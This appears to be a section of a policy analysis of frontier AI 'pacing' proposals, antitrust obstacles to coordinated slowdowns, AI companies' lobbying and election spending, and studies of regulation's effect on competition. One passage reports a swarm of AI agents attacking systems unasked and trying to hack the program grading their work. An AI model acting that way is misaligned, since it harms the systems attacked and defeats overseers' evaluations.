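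### From an employees' letter to an outline for Congress

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems advance. The word spread through *Pacing the Frontier*, a 28 July 2026 statement by employees of frontier AI companies. An early copy had 1,171 signatures, and Willison counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signers wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that competition kept each company from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

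Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki signed the request for tools, as did John Schulman of Thinking Machines Lab and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Both of the latter companies are well-funded challengers that strict rules might hold back. Their support counts a little against the idea that the leaders want pacing in order to stay ahead, though signing didn't commit anyone to a particular rule.

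In the September essay, Amodei moved from proposing tools to proposing an actual slowdown, for two reasons. First, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since the summer, which is known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. He proposed that each frontier company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an understanding with China.

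The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within a day (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Huang had already publicly opposed it.

Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation on 30 November. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and has five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
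- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models and could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors do.
- A speed limit would impose a waiting period before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- An agency would block models that passed set levels of capability without matching progress in safety and security.

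Amodei rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. As in the June framework, he wanted states to keep most of their power to legislate, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they obeyed the rules. By Yandle's reasoning, support for liability counts in his favour. But he wanted to keep the existing standard, under which a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care, and which costs Anthropic less than a stricter standard would.

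The power to block training goes further than anything in Anthropic's June framework. Parekh compared the second and fifth principles, taken together, to "a license to train". The agency could stop a model for lacking safeguards even if no disaster was imminent. This brings Amodei's position close to supporting the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023.

The newest idea is a speed limit. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted one of 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors. A company could keep using its old model during the wait, so the amount of work it lost would depend on how much better the new model was at research. If the new model made researchers 20% faster, a 90-day wait would lose the equivalent of 18 days' work at the old pace, and a 14-day wait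 about three. If it doubled their pace, the 90-day wait would lose 90 days' work. A speed limit would therefore slow research only a little in normal times but much more if self-improvement took off, which is when Amodei wants it to work.

OpenAI published its own essay on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become, which would rise only as safeguards proved effective. They named no government role and no means of enforcement, so their plan looks more like an agreement among companies.

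### Why competitors may not simply agree

Companies form a cartel when they agree to compete less, usually by charging more or producing less. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to improve their models more slowly, each could spend less on training, keep its current model on sale for longer and feel less pressure to cut prices. Unlike the members of an ordinary cartel, they could still sell as much of their existing products as customers wanted. Customers would go without the better or cheaper models that competition would have brought.

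In the United States, agreements between companies to slow down fall mainly under section 1 of the Sherman Act. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026) explained in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could easily be treated as an agreement to limit output, which is one of those kinds.

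Safety might not be a defence even if a court did weigh benefits against harm. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thought judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe that would mostly hurt people outside the market, but a company's lawyers would not want to spend years in court testing that argument.

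The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. A company that stops on its own runs little risk because it has agreed to nothing, but it mostly lets another company take the lead. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tells them when to stop, the arrangement is easier to defend. A formal pact is the riskiest design. To last, it needs commitments, notice to the other members, verification and consequences for cheating, all of which would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had conspired.

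In his September essay, Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the day after that his policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, within a week of the essay, four consumers sued the three companies and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found that the complaint relied on public statements and press reports and did not allege that the safety concerns were fake. After the engineers' case, the plaintiffs hardly need to allege that. They treat the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew what they were doing was risky.

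Other critics call safety a pretext. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) described the companies' call for an exemption as "a ruse". A critic quoted in *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published by the conservative outlet The Patriot Post, told the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended so that they could "form a cartel".

The accusation is plausible if the companies could do their safety work without an antitrust waiver. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks they largely could, and argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the experts on the panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission,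 which can tell companies in advance how they view a planned arrangement. One panellist warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt only the sharing of threat information from antitrust law. The companies could exchange warnings under such a law but still break the Sherman Act by agreeing on a release schedule. Someone who sincerely wanted a joint pause and someone who wanted a cartel would both have reason to ask for more than current law clearly allows.

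Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute. If Congress ordered developers to stop at certain levels of capability, obeying would not be a conspiracy. Companies may also lobby together for such a law. The Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that competitors could campaign jointly for legislation even if they wanted to hurt their rivals. The case concerned railroads campaigning against truckers, the same contest that produced the truck weight limits Stigler studied.

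Amodei's November outline takes this legal route, but a statute solves only the legal problem. Cartels tend to collapse because members cheat, and an agency that enforced a common pace would prevent cheating at public expense. But the companies would lose control of the pace. The agency might slow them down more than they wanted or let a competitor proceed, so it would matter a great deal who ran it and whose tests it used.

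### Who gains when the leaders slow down

Amodei addressed this suspicion directly in his August post. He said Anthropic's preferred kind of pacing would slow the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up", which would hurt the frontier companies and help challengers, including open-weight developers. A month later, he wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which at first seems to contradict his earlier claim.

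In an invented example, a leader is three months ahead of a runner-up and nine months ahead of a challenger, and all three progress at the same speed. A rule then forces some of them to work at half speed for a long time. The table gives each gap in months of work at normal speed.

| Who must slow down | Runner-up's gap after a year | Challenger's gap after a year | Time for runner-up to match the leader's present model | Time for challenger to match it |
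|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 months | 9 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| The leader, and anyone who draws level | None | 3 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| The leader and the runner-up | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Everyone | 3 months | 9 months | 6 months | 18 months |

If the rule holds back only the leader, everyone else gains on it, and Amodei's August claim is right.

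His November outline is closer to the third case, because it covers companies "at or near" the frontier and, by his own account, the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. In that case the challenger catches up with the runner-up, as he promised, but the leader stays just as far ahead of its closest competitor, which now needs twice as long to match the leader's present model. Both of his statements are partly true, because pacing reduces the leader's advantage over distant rivals and prolongs its advantage over the rival most likely to take its customers.

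If every company halves its pace, the gaps in ability stay the same, but the leader's present model stays ahead for twice as long. The challenger does worst because it is furthest behind, and in a complete freeze it would never catch up. Critics of regulatory capture should fear this kind of slowdown, and Amodei says he doesn't want it.

Other measures could still put a challenger in the last row of the table, even though the pacing rule exempts it. This would happen if the challenger depends on distillation or imported chips and limits on these cut its speed by half. Amodei intends this effect for Chinese companies, since he wants to preserve the American lead, but an American startup that relied on distillation could end up in the same position by accident. Anyone judging how the proposals affect competition therefore has to read them together.

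The leading companies might also welcome a slowdown that left every company's relative position unchanged. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) believes that concern about safety motivates the proposal, but argues that a slowdown would also ease several business problems that rapid improvement has created for the frontier companies. He calls these problems overhangs.

The fifth principle works differently from a speed limit, because a capability threshold applies to any company that reaches it. Amodei prefers these thresholds to a cap on computation because they reward companies for making models safer. Whether they would also help challengers depends on how much of their safety work the leaders share. A challenger a year behind the leader may find a threshold easier to pass if the leader has published its safety methods by then, but may be stuck at a level the leader has already passed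 if getting further requires a large security team and years of unpublished research.

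## What the companies lobbied for, compared with what they said

A chief executive risks little by calling for strict rules in an essay, but a letter to legislators about a particular clause can change what the company has to do. Since 2022, Anthropic and OpenAI have used their letters and draft bills to push for weaker clauses much more often than for clauses that would burden smaller rivals, though the two companies have behaved quite differently.

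### OpenAI in Brussels

Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency on 16 May 2023. Eight days later, in London, he said that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's draft AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. He dropped the threat within two days.

By then OpenAI had been lobbying on the Act for about a year. In June 2023 *TIME* published a white paper that the company had sent to EU officials the previous September. Some lawmakers wanted to classify general-purpose systems as "high risk", a category with heavy testing, documentation and human oversight duties. OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. On that view, most of the duties would fall on the customers. The text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 kept general-purpose models out of the high-risk category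 and gave them separate duties.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument, since a law organised around uses is a poor fit for a model with thousands of them. The white paper also predates ChatGPT, so Altman could have changed his mind before he testified. That is a weaker excuse for his complaint in London. Perhaps the simplest explanation is that the American licence would have applied later, to more capable models, while the European duties would have applied to products OpenAI was already selling.

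AI companies trailing the leaders also lobbied for weaker rules. In interviews with Wei and colleagues, two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Another expert described attempts to widen the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models and raise its computation threshold.

### The letters on SB 1047

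Lansing writes that Anthropic "publicly opposed" SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The company's two letters show something more complicated.

In July 2024 Anthropic told the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that its position was "support if amended". It wanted the state to penalise developers mainly when a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, not for having an inadequate safety plan beforehand. The quality of the plan would then help determine whether a developer was liable. Anthropic also wanted the bill to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models, which it feared would write rigid rules without enough expertise.

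In August, legislators made several of the changes Anthropic had sought. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that he was not certain and listed his remaining concerns. Anthropic never formally endorsed the bill.

On the same day, 21 August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener opposing the bill. He argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that a state law could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that the bill covered anyone doing business in the state, so companies could not avoid it by moving away. He said he too would prefer a federal law but doubted that Congress would pass one. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, complained that Altman had called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed. OpenAI could answer that Altman had always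 asked for a federal agency, but accepting only federal rules commits the company to little while Congress isn't passing any.

Anthropic's amendments probably weakened the bill, because the state would have had fewer ways to act before anyone was hurt. They did not make it harder for small companies to comply. If anything, small companies gain more than large ones from the removal of an agency that could issue detailed rules.

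### Laws that passed

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the transparency law that California passed the following year. Anthropic wrote that the law's requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", so the company would have to change very little. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law to avoid new compliance costs while forcing competitors up to the same level. Anthropic's statement fits that description, except that Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as competitors that had already adopted similar practices.

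Anthropic's other argument for the law was that it would prevent developers from quietly abandoning transparency later. Anthropic made this argument in its plan for complying with the law, the first that a major company published, according to Wu (2025) in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*.

OpenAI did not campaign against SB 53 as it had against SB 1047. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Most large developers had already signed one or the other. A startup would have had to sign one or follow California's rules, so this is one of the few requests in the record that would have helped established companies more than new ones.

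New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the state legislature in June 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had no official position but thought the bill too broad and a risk to smaller companies. Alex Bores, the assemblyman who co-wrote it, said it would not affect those companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI then welcomed the Act, which was easy to support because it now required little that California did not.

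Anthropic and OpenAI have since disagreed over a Massachusetts bill. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic supported the Senate's version, while OpenAI's policy executives wrote to lawmakers objecting to the language on AI and recommending a requirement like the one in an Illinois bill. Anthropic's allies in Massachusetts included Encode, an advocacy group that soon afterward attacked the company over its federal proposal.

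CSIS compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed while those that "mirror industrial practice" became law. Legislators find it easier to require something when companies have shown that it can be done, so this pattern does not necessarily mean that the companies wrote the laws. But companies that invent safety practices still gain a good deal of influence over later legislation, whether or not they lobby for it.

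### Overriding the states

OpenAI has sought federal preemption of state laws more consistently than Anthropic. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws and proposed that they work voluntarily with federal testers in return, which would have replaced binding rules with voluntary ones. By June 2026 it was also offering compulsory audits and evaluations. Khan notes that this proposal came out the day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders, so Altman could present it in person while Congress was considering its own draft.

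In 2025, Anthropic's private lobbying matched its public position on a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei wrote an essay opposing the ban, and *Semafor* reported that the company was lobbying members of Congress to vote against it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that the company's June 2026 framework likewise accepted preemption of state laws only alongside a "rigorous" federal law.

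How much that promise is worth depends on what Anthropic considers rigorous. In October its own draft gave an indication.

### The bill Anthropic took to Congress

On 16 October, ten days before Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing lawmakers. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in its June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

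The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Blocking one would take several steps:

1. An independent evaluator, whom the developer may pay, finds such a risk and tells the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
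2. Commerce decides whether to ask a federal court in Washington for an order, and has to make its own detailed case.
3. A judge decides without deferring to Commerce or to the evaluator, and must consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Fifty deaths is a fairly low threshold for a catastrophe, although Lansing thought the figure needed no comment. It matches the threshold in California's law, and a higher number would make a model harder to block. The word "imminent" is probably more restrictive than the number. If an evaluator found that a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the danger would be serious, but it would depend on somebody deciding to try, which might happen next week or in three years. The developer's lawyers would therefore say that the danger was not imminent.

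Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July, based on their own June draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found Anthropic's version much weaker. It let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act had standards and licensing for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only another act of Congress could tighten the rules. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, pointed out that the judge would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it.

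The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including the one Anthropic had endorsed. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same. Anthropic's text went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a suspension order harder to get than it is today. Anthropic's head of state relations, Cesar Fernandez, had already said in July that only the federal government should be able to block a release. But with such a narrow federal power, the restriction on states would leave very few ways to stop a dangerous model.

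Hashim gave the draft some credit for addressing containment failures and automated AI research, and he preferred its security provisions to those in the FRONTIER Act.

The draft does not fit Sacks's accusation. Every frontier developer would benefit from the limits on blocking, and cheap, unlicensed evaluators would most help the companies least able to afford compliance. If the draft is an attempt at capture, it aims to weaken rules rather than keep competitors out. Of everything the company did before its offering, the draft is also the most useful evidence for a critic who suspects a financial motive, because Amodei asked in his essays for powers that might delay Anthropic's products while the company's lobbyists were circulating a text that would make delays unlikely.

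A less cynical explanation is that Anthropic wanted to prevent another order like the one against Fable 5. The draft would let only Commerce suspend a model, and only after convincing a judge. Anthropic had also objected to enforcement before harm occurred, and to a new agency with wide discretion, in its 2024 letter on SB 1047, long before it had any dispute with the Trump administration or plans for an IPO. A limit on arbitrary shutdowns can serve the public as well as the company. The self-certified evaluators are harder to justify this way, although a hostile administration with the power to license evaluators could misuse it by rejecting any that Anthropic hired.

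Anthropic retreated on preemption within days. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording was "not precise enough", and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company had told lawmakers it would rewrite that part. In his November outline, six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for far more than the draft contained. Until Anthropic circulates a revised text, nobody can tell whether its position has changed or whether Amodei asks for more in public than his lobbyists do in private.

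Anthropic may also have affected a separate Senate bill. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said a bill from Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. A later headline from the market news service Newsquawk (2026), citing Punchbowl, attributed a delay in the senators' agreement to disagreements with Anthropic. If that is right, the company had more influence in Washington than its failure to get a law passed suggests. But how to interpret that influence depends on whether Anthropic wanted the bill stronger or weaker, and the headline isn't enough to establish which.

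### Money in the 2026 elections

Much of the political money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and includes super PACs and a nonprofit called Public First Action.

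| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $12.5 million each (to March 2026) | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit; Amodei, $1 million to a super PAC |
| Raised | $75.5 million by 31 March 2026 | Over $80 million by 30 June 2026, by its own account |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

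Brockman is OpenAI's president, and Andreessen and Horowitz run the venture capital firm named after them. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans had supplied more than 99% of Leading the Future's money by the end of March. OpenAI itself does not appear among the main donors, but its president was paying to defeat politicians who wrote AI safety laws while its chief executive was asking for such laws.

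Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, on condition that the group not use the money to influence elections (Anthropic, 2026). The condition has less effect than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the group's public education, other donors' money becomes available for campaigns. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the group's total before the July donation, so Anthropic's $40 million would have been at most about 40% of the total after it. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), Anthropic's executives and employees also supplied much of the $3.4 million that the Public First super PAC raised in the second quarter.

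AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). More than a quarter of that went to one Democratic primary in New York, where Bores was running for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal records to put the amount at $21.3 million, slightly less than the total from the table. Bores lost, even though more AI money was spent supporting him than opposing him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither side won much on policy.

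Both networks did badly in the general election. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost, and the network finished with just over $20 million left. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and campaign finance observers told him the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres. He also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that a watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules.

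Donations to these groups add up to much more than the $79 million spent on congressional races. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors by late September. Elon Musk gave even more to help Republicans, at least $276 million since July according to Shultz's *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (2026). Musk owns a frontier AI business, but he has so many other interests in Washington that not all of this should be counted as AI lobbying. Shultz also reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown has begun giving to Republican causes while handling the company's relations with the White House.

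### What the critics own

Many of the people who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture would lose money if its proposals became law. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, the three startups that WIRED's reporter named as most likely to reach the coverage thresholds. It also holds stakes in OpenAI and xAI. A rule that exempted two-person startups but covered well-funded challengers would apply to companies in the firm's portfolio.

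Sacks kept many of his investments while he advised the White House on AI. *The New York Times* counted 708 technology holdings in November 2025, at least 449 of them in companies with some connection to AI. His spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest. The White House had given him ethics waivers after he agreed to sell some of his holdings, which allowed him to do the work lawfully while he still had a financial interest in the rules.

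Jensen Huang's interests are more mixed. In 2025 he said that Amodei thought AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Anthropic denied. Aside from its interest in selling to China, Nvidia gains when more companies train models, and open models help create customers for its hardware. But Nvidia invested in Anthropic in November 2025, so a law that protected Anthropic from competition would benefit Nvidia as a shareholder. Huang evidently thinks the chip business matters more, or sincerely believes that Amodei is wrong.

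Wei and colleagues question whether some companies' accusations of capture are sincere, because the accusations appear to serve the companies' own interests. Their examples include Andreessen; Yann LeCun, who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was giving away its Llama models; and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

The accusation may still be true. Investors in a company's rivals have a strong incentive to find out how a bill would harm them, and they may be the first to notice a real problem. Their claims, like Amodei's, should be checked against the text of the bill. Most critics of the October draft come from a different group. Calvin and Bullock work for nonprofits and complain that Anthropic's rules are too weak.

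### Two studies of industry influence

Wei and colleagues also asked their experts how AI companies influence policy. They showed each expert a table of possible channels, asked for additions, and asked which channels mattered most at the time. Two researchers independently coded the transcripts of the 17 interviews.

| Channel | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
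| Advocacy: meetings, events and ordinary lobbying | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
| Status: deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

The experts therefore worried more about who frames the debate over regulation than about money. Some feared that the safety policies companies publish voluntarily, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, would set the agenda for regulation, and SB 53 later turned such policies into law. Another concern was companies regularly telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. Donations ranked low among the experts' concerns in early 2024, but one expert expected them to become important, and they did with the arrival of the super PACs.

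Wei and colleagues also write that many companies that support regulation publicly are "often much less supportive in private". One expert in the study said that trade associations generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI. This lets a company support a bill under its own name while its association opposes it. Yet most of the experts did not think US policy had already been captured.

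Seventeen interviews can show which channels informed people worry about, but not how much each one changes the law. The researchers found some participants through personal referrals. They interviewed nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models, so no current employee could defend the companies' motives. Showing people a list of channels also makes them more likely to mention the ones on it.

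In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to count instances of capture in news coverage. They built a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms in five categories from earlier research and media reports. They then read 100 news articles published around the EU AI Act negotiations and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and marked each passage that described one of the mechanisms. They found 249 instances.

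Birhane and colleagues found that the most common categories of capture were influence over public discussion and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The arguments most often used to justify capture were "regulation stifles innovation", "red tape" and "national interest". All three are arguments for fewer rules, whereas a company that wanted a strict law to shut out competitors would argue for more.

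The study relies on news coverage, so it leaves out private lobbying that journalists didn't report. For much of the period, European governments were negotiating a strict law that companies were trying to soften, so anti-regulation arguments were bound to be common. The study also defines capture far more broadly than Carpenter and Moss do. A company can break copyright law without influencing any regulator, and an instance can be counted even if no policy changed. The 249 instances give a good picture of the industry's arguments but don't reliably show how often it succeeds in influencing policy.

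### Which way the effort went

Federal disclosures name the bills a company lobbied on and the total it spent, but not which side it took, so nobody can add up the industry's lobbying for and against regulation. Election money was more evenly split than critics of either camp tend to suggest. Public First, which favors stricter rules, and Leading the Future, on the other side, each raised at least $75 million. Before 2026, supporters of stricter rules had no group like Public First. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.

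The letters and drafts lean more clearly towards weaker rules. OpenAI resisted the high-risk category in Europe, opposed SB 1047, asked for a way around SB 53 and objected to the Massachusetts bill. It now supports federal audits, but as part of a plan that would override the states. Anthropic's lobbying has matched its speeches more closely. It opposed the ban on state laws when much of the industry wanted one, endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and backed the Massachusetts bill against OpenAI's objections. But in 2024 and again in 2026, it tried to narrow the government's power to intervene before a disaster, the power Amodei asks for most insistently in his essays.

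There is little evidence that either company tried to write rules against small competitors. OpenAI's request for alternative ways of complying with SB 53 would have helped established companies, and Anthropic's campaign against distillation could also help them. But Anthropic publicly objected to RAISE because of the burden on smaller companies, and its October draft would have made compliance cheaper for everyone. Critics can still argue that the companies are waiting to ask for barriers to competition until Congress is ready to pass a law. So far, the documents support the safety advocates' view that Anthropic asks for too little more strongly than the investors' view that it asks for too much.

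## What regulation did to competition in other industries

A company's lobbying shows what it wanted from a law, but the law may affect its competitors differently. AI regulation is too new for anyone to have measured that effect. Even California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. But economists have measured the effect of regulation on competition in other industries, and some companies asked for regulation long enough ago that we know the results.

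### Europe's data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how organisations collect, share and use personal data. Regulators have been able to enforce it since 25 May 2018. It covers companies of every size, with only minor exemptions for small ones. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue.

Websites depend on outside vendors for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, which often use personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used just before the GDPR deadline and repeatedly until the end of 2018. In the first week after the deadline, the average number of vendors per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4, and the smaller vendors lost the most.

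The table shows how this affected the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration. Economists calculate it by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000.

| Type of vendor | Index before the deadline | Index a week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | +17% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25% |
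| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +6% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +4% |

The vendors' own compliance costs may have had little to do with this, because their customers made the cuts. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and another advertising vendor, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites preferred big vendors because their products were better or because they seemed legally safer. A rule can therefore help market leaders even when every competitor can afford to comply.

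By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, but advertising, which regulators had scrutinised most, was still 6.3% more concentrated. The overall recovery might mean the harm to competition was temporary. It might also mean websites learned that they could ignore the law, because regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. The study has no data on prices. It also has no control group, because the GDPR changed how sites outside Europe behaved too. Johnson and colleagues trust the first-week figures most, because other trends had little time to affect them.

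The best-known estimate of harm to small developers comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect. These apps were little used, with a combined market share of only about 3.3%.

The fall in new apps was more serious. The number of new apps dropped by 47%, and the number that reached 100,000 installations dropped by 40%. If developers could predict which apps would succeed, higher costs would mostly have stopped apps that were going to fail. Since successes fell almost as much, Janßen and colleagues concluded that the law had prevented many apps people would have liked. They estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps, not counting any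 benefit from better privacy.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the missing apps itself. Google announced a minimum technical standard in late 2017 and began its first big purge of outdated apps in 2018. Apple's App Store, which had always removed old apps, saw no similar drop. This evidence seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of all apps.

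It is less of a problem for the estimate of lost entry, because new apps fell by about half on Apple's store as well. But the decline began on both stores before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law, though something else that affected both stores could explain it. Their survey of 650 German developers is more direct evidence. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. So the law probably did reduce the number of apps, though perhaps by much less than the headline figures.

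*Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no visible change after the GDPR in the distribution of trackers, the software in mobile apps that collects data about users. The law did create a market for tools that ask website visitors for consent. According to *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024), fewer than 20 companies offered these tools before the GDPR. Iubenda had supplied more than 40% of the websites using one in the countries the law covers, but newcomers quickly eroded its lead.

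*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of the research, described small and medium-sized companies as being at a growing disadvantage. It relied partly on the 17% rise in vendor concentration, which had faded within about six months.

### Entry across the American economy

In a competitive economy, new companies should enter profitable industries. *The Failure of Free Entry* (Gutiérrez and Philippon, 2019) tests this using Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. A high Q in an industry means investors expect good returns there, which should attract competitors. It did until the late 1990s, but since then the number of companies has grown no faster in high-Q industries than in others.

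Gutiérrez and Philippon tested technology, finance, economies of scale and regulation as possible causes, and found strong support only for regulation. As rules accumulated in an industry, companies with fewer than 500 employees fell behind larger ones, especially if the industry lobbied heavily. From the 1970s to the 1990s, incumbents' profit margins hardly changed after a big increase in regulation. In the most recent decade of the data, they rose by about 4 percentage points after such increases, as Stigler would have predicted. The average margin was around 13%.

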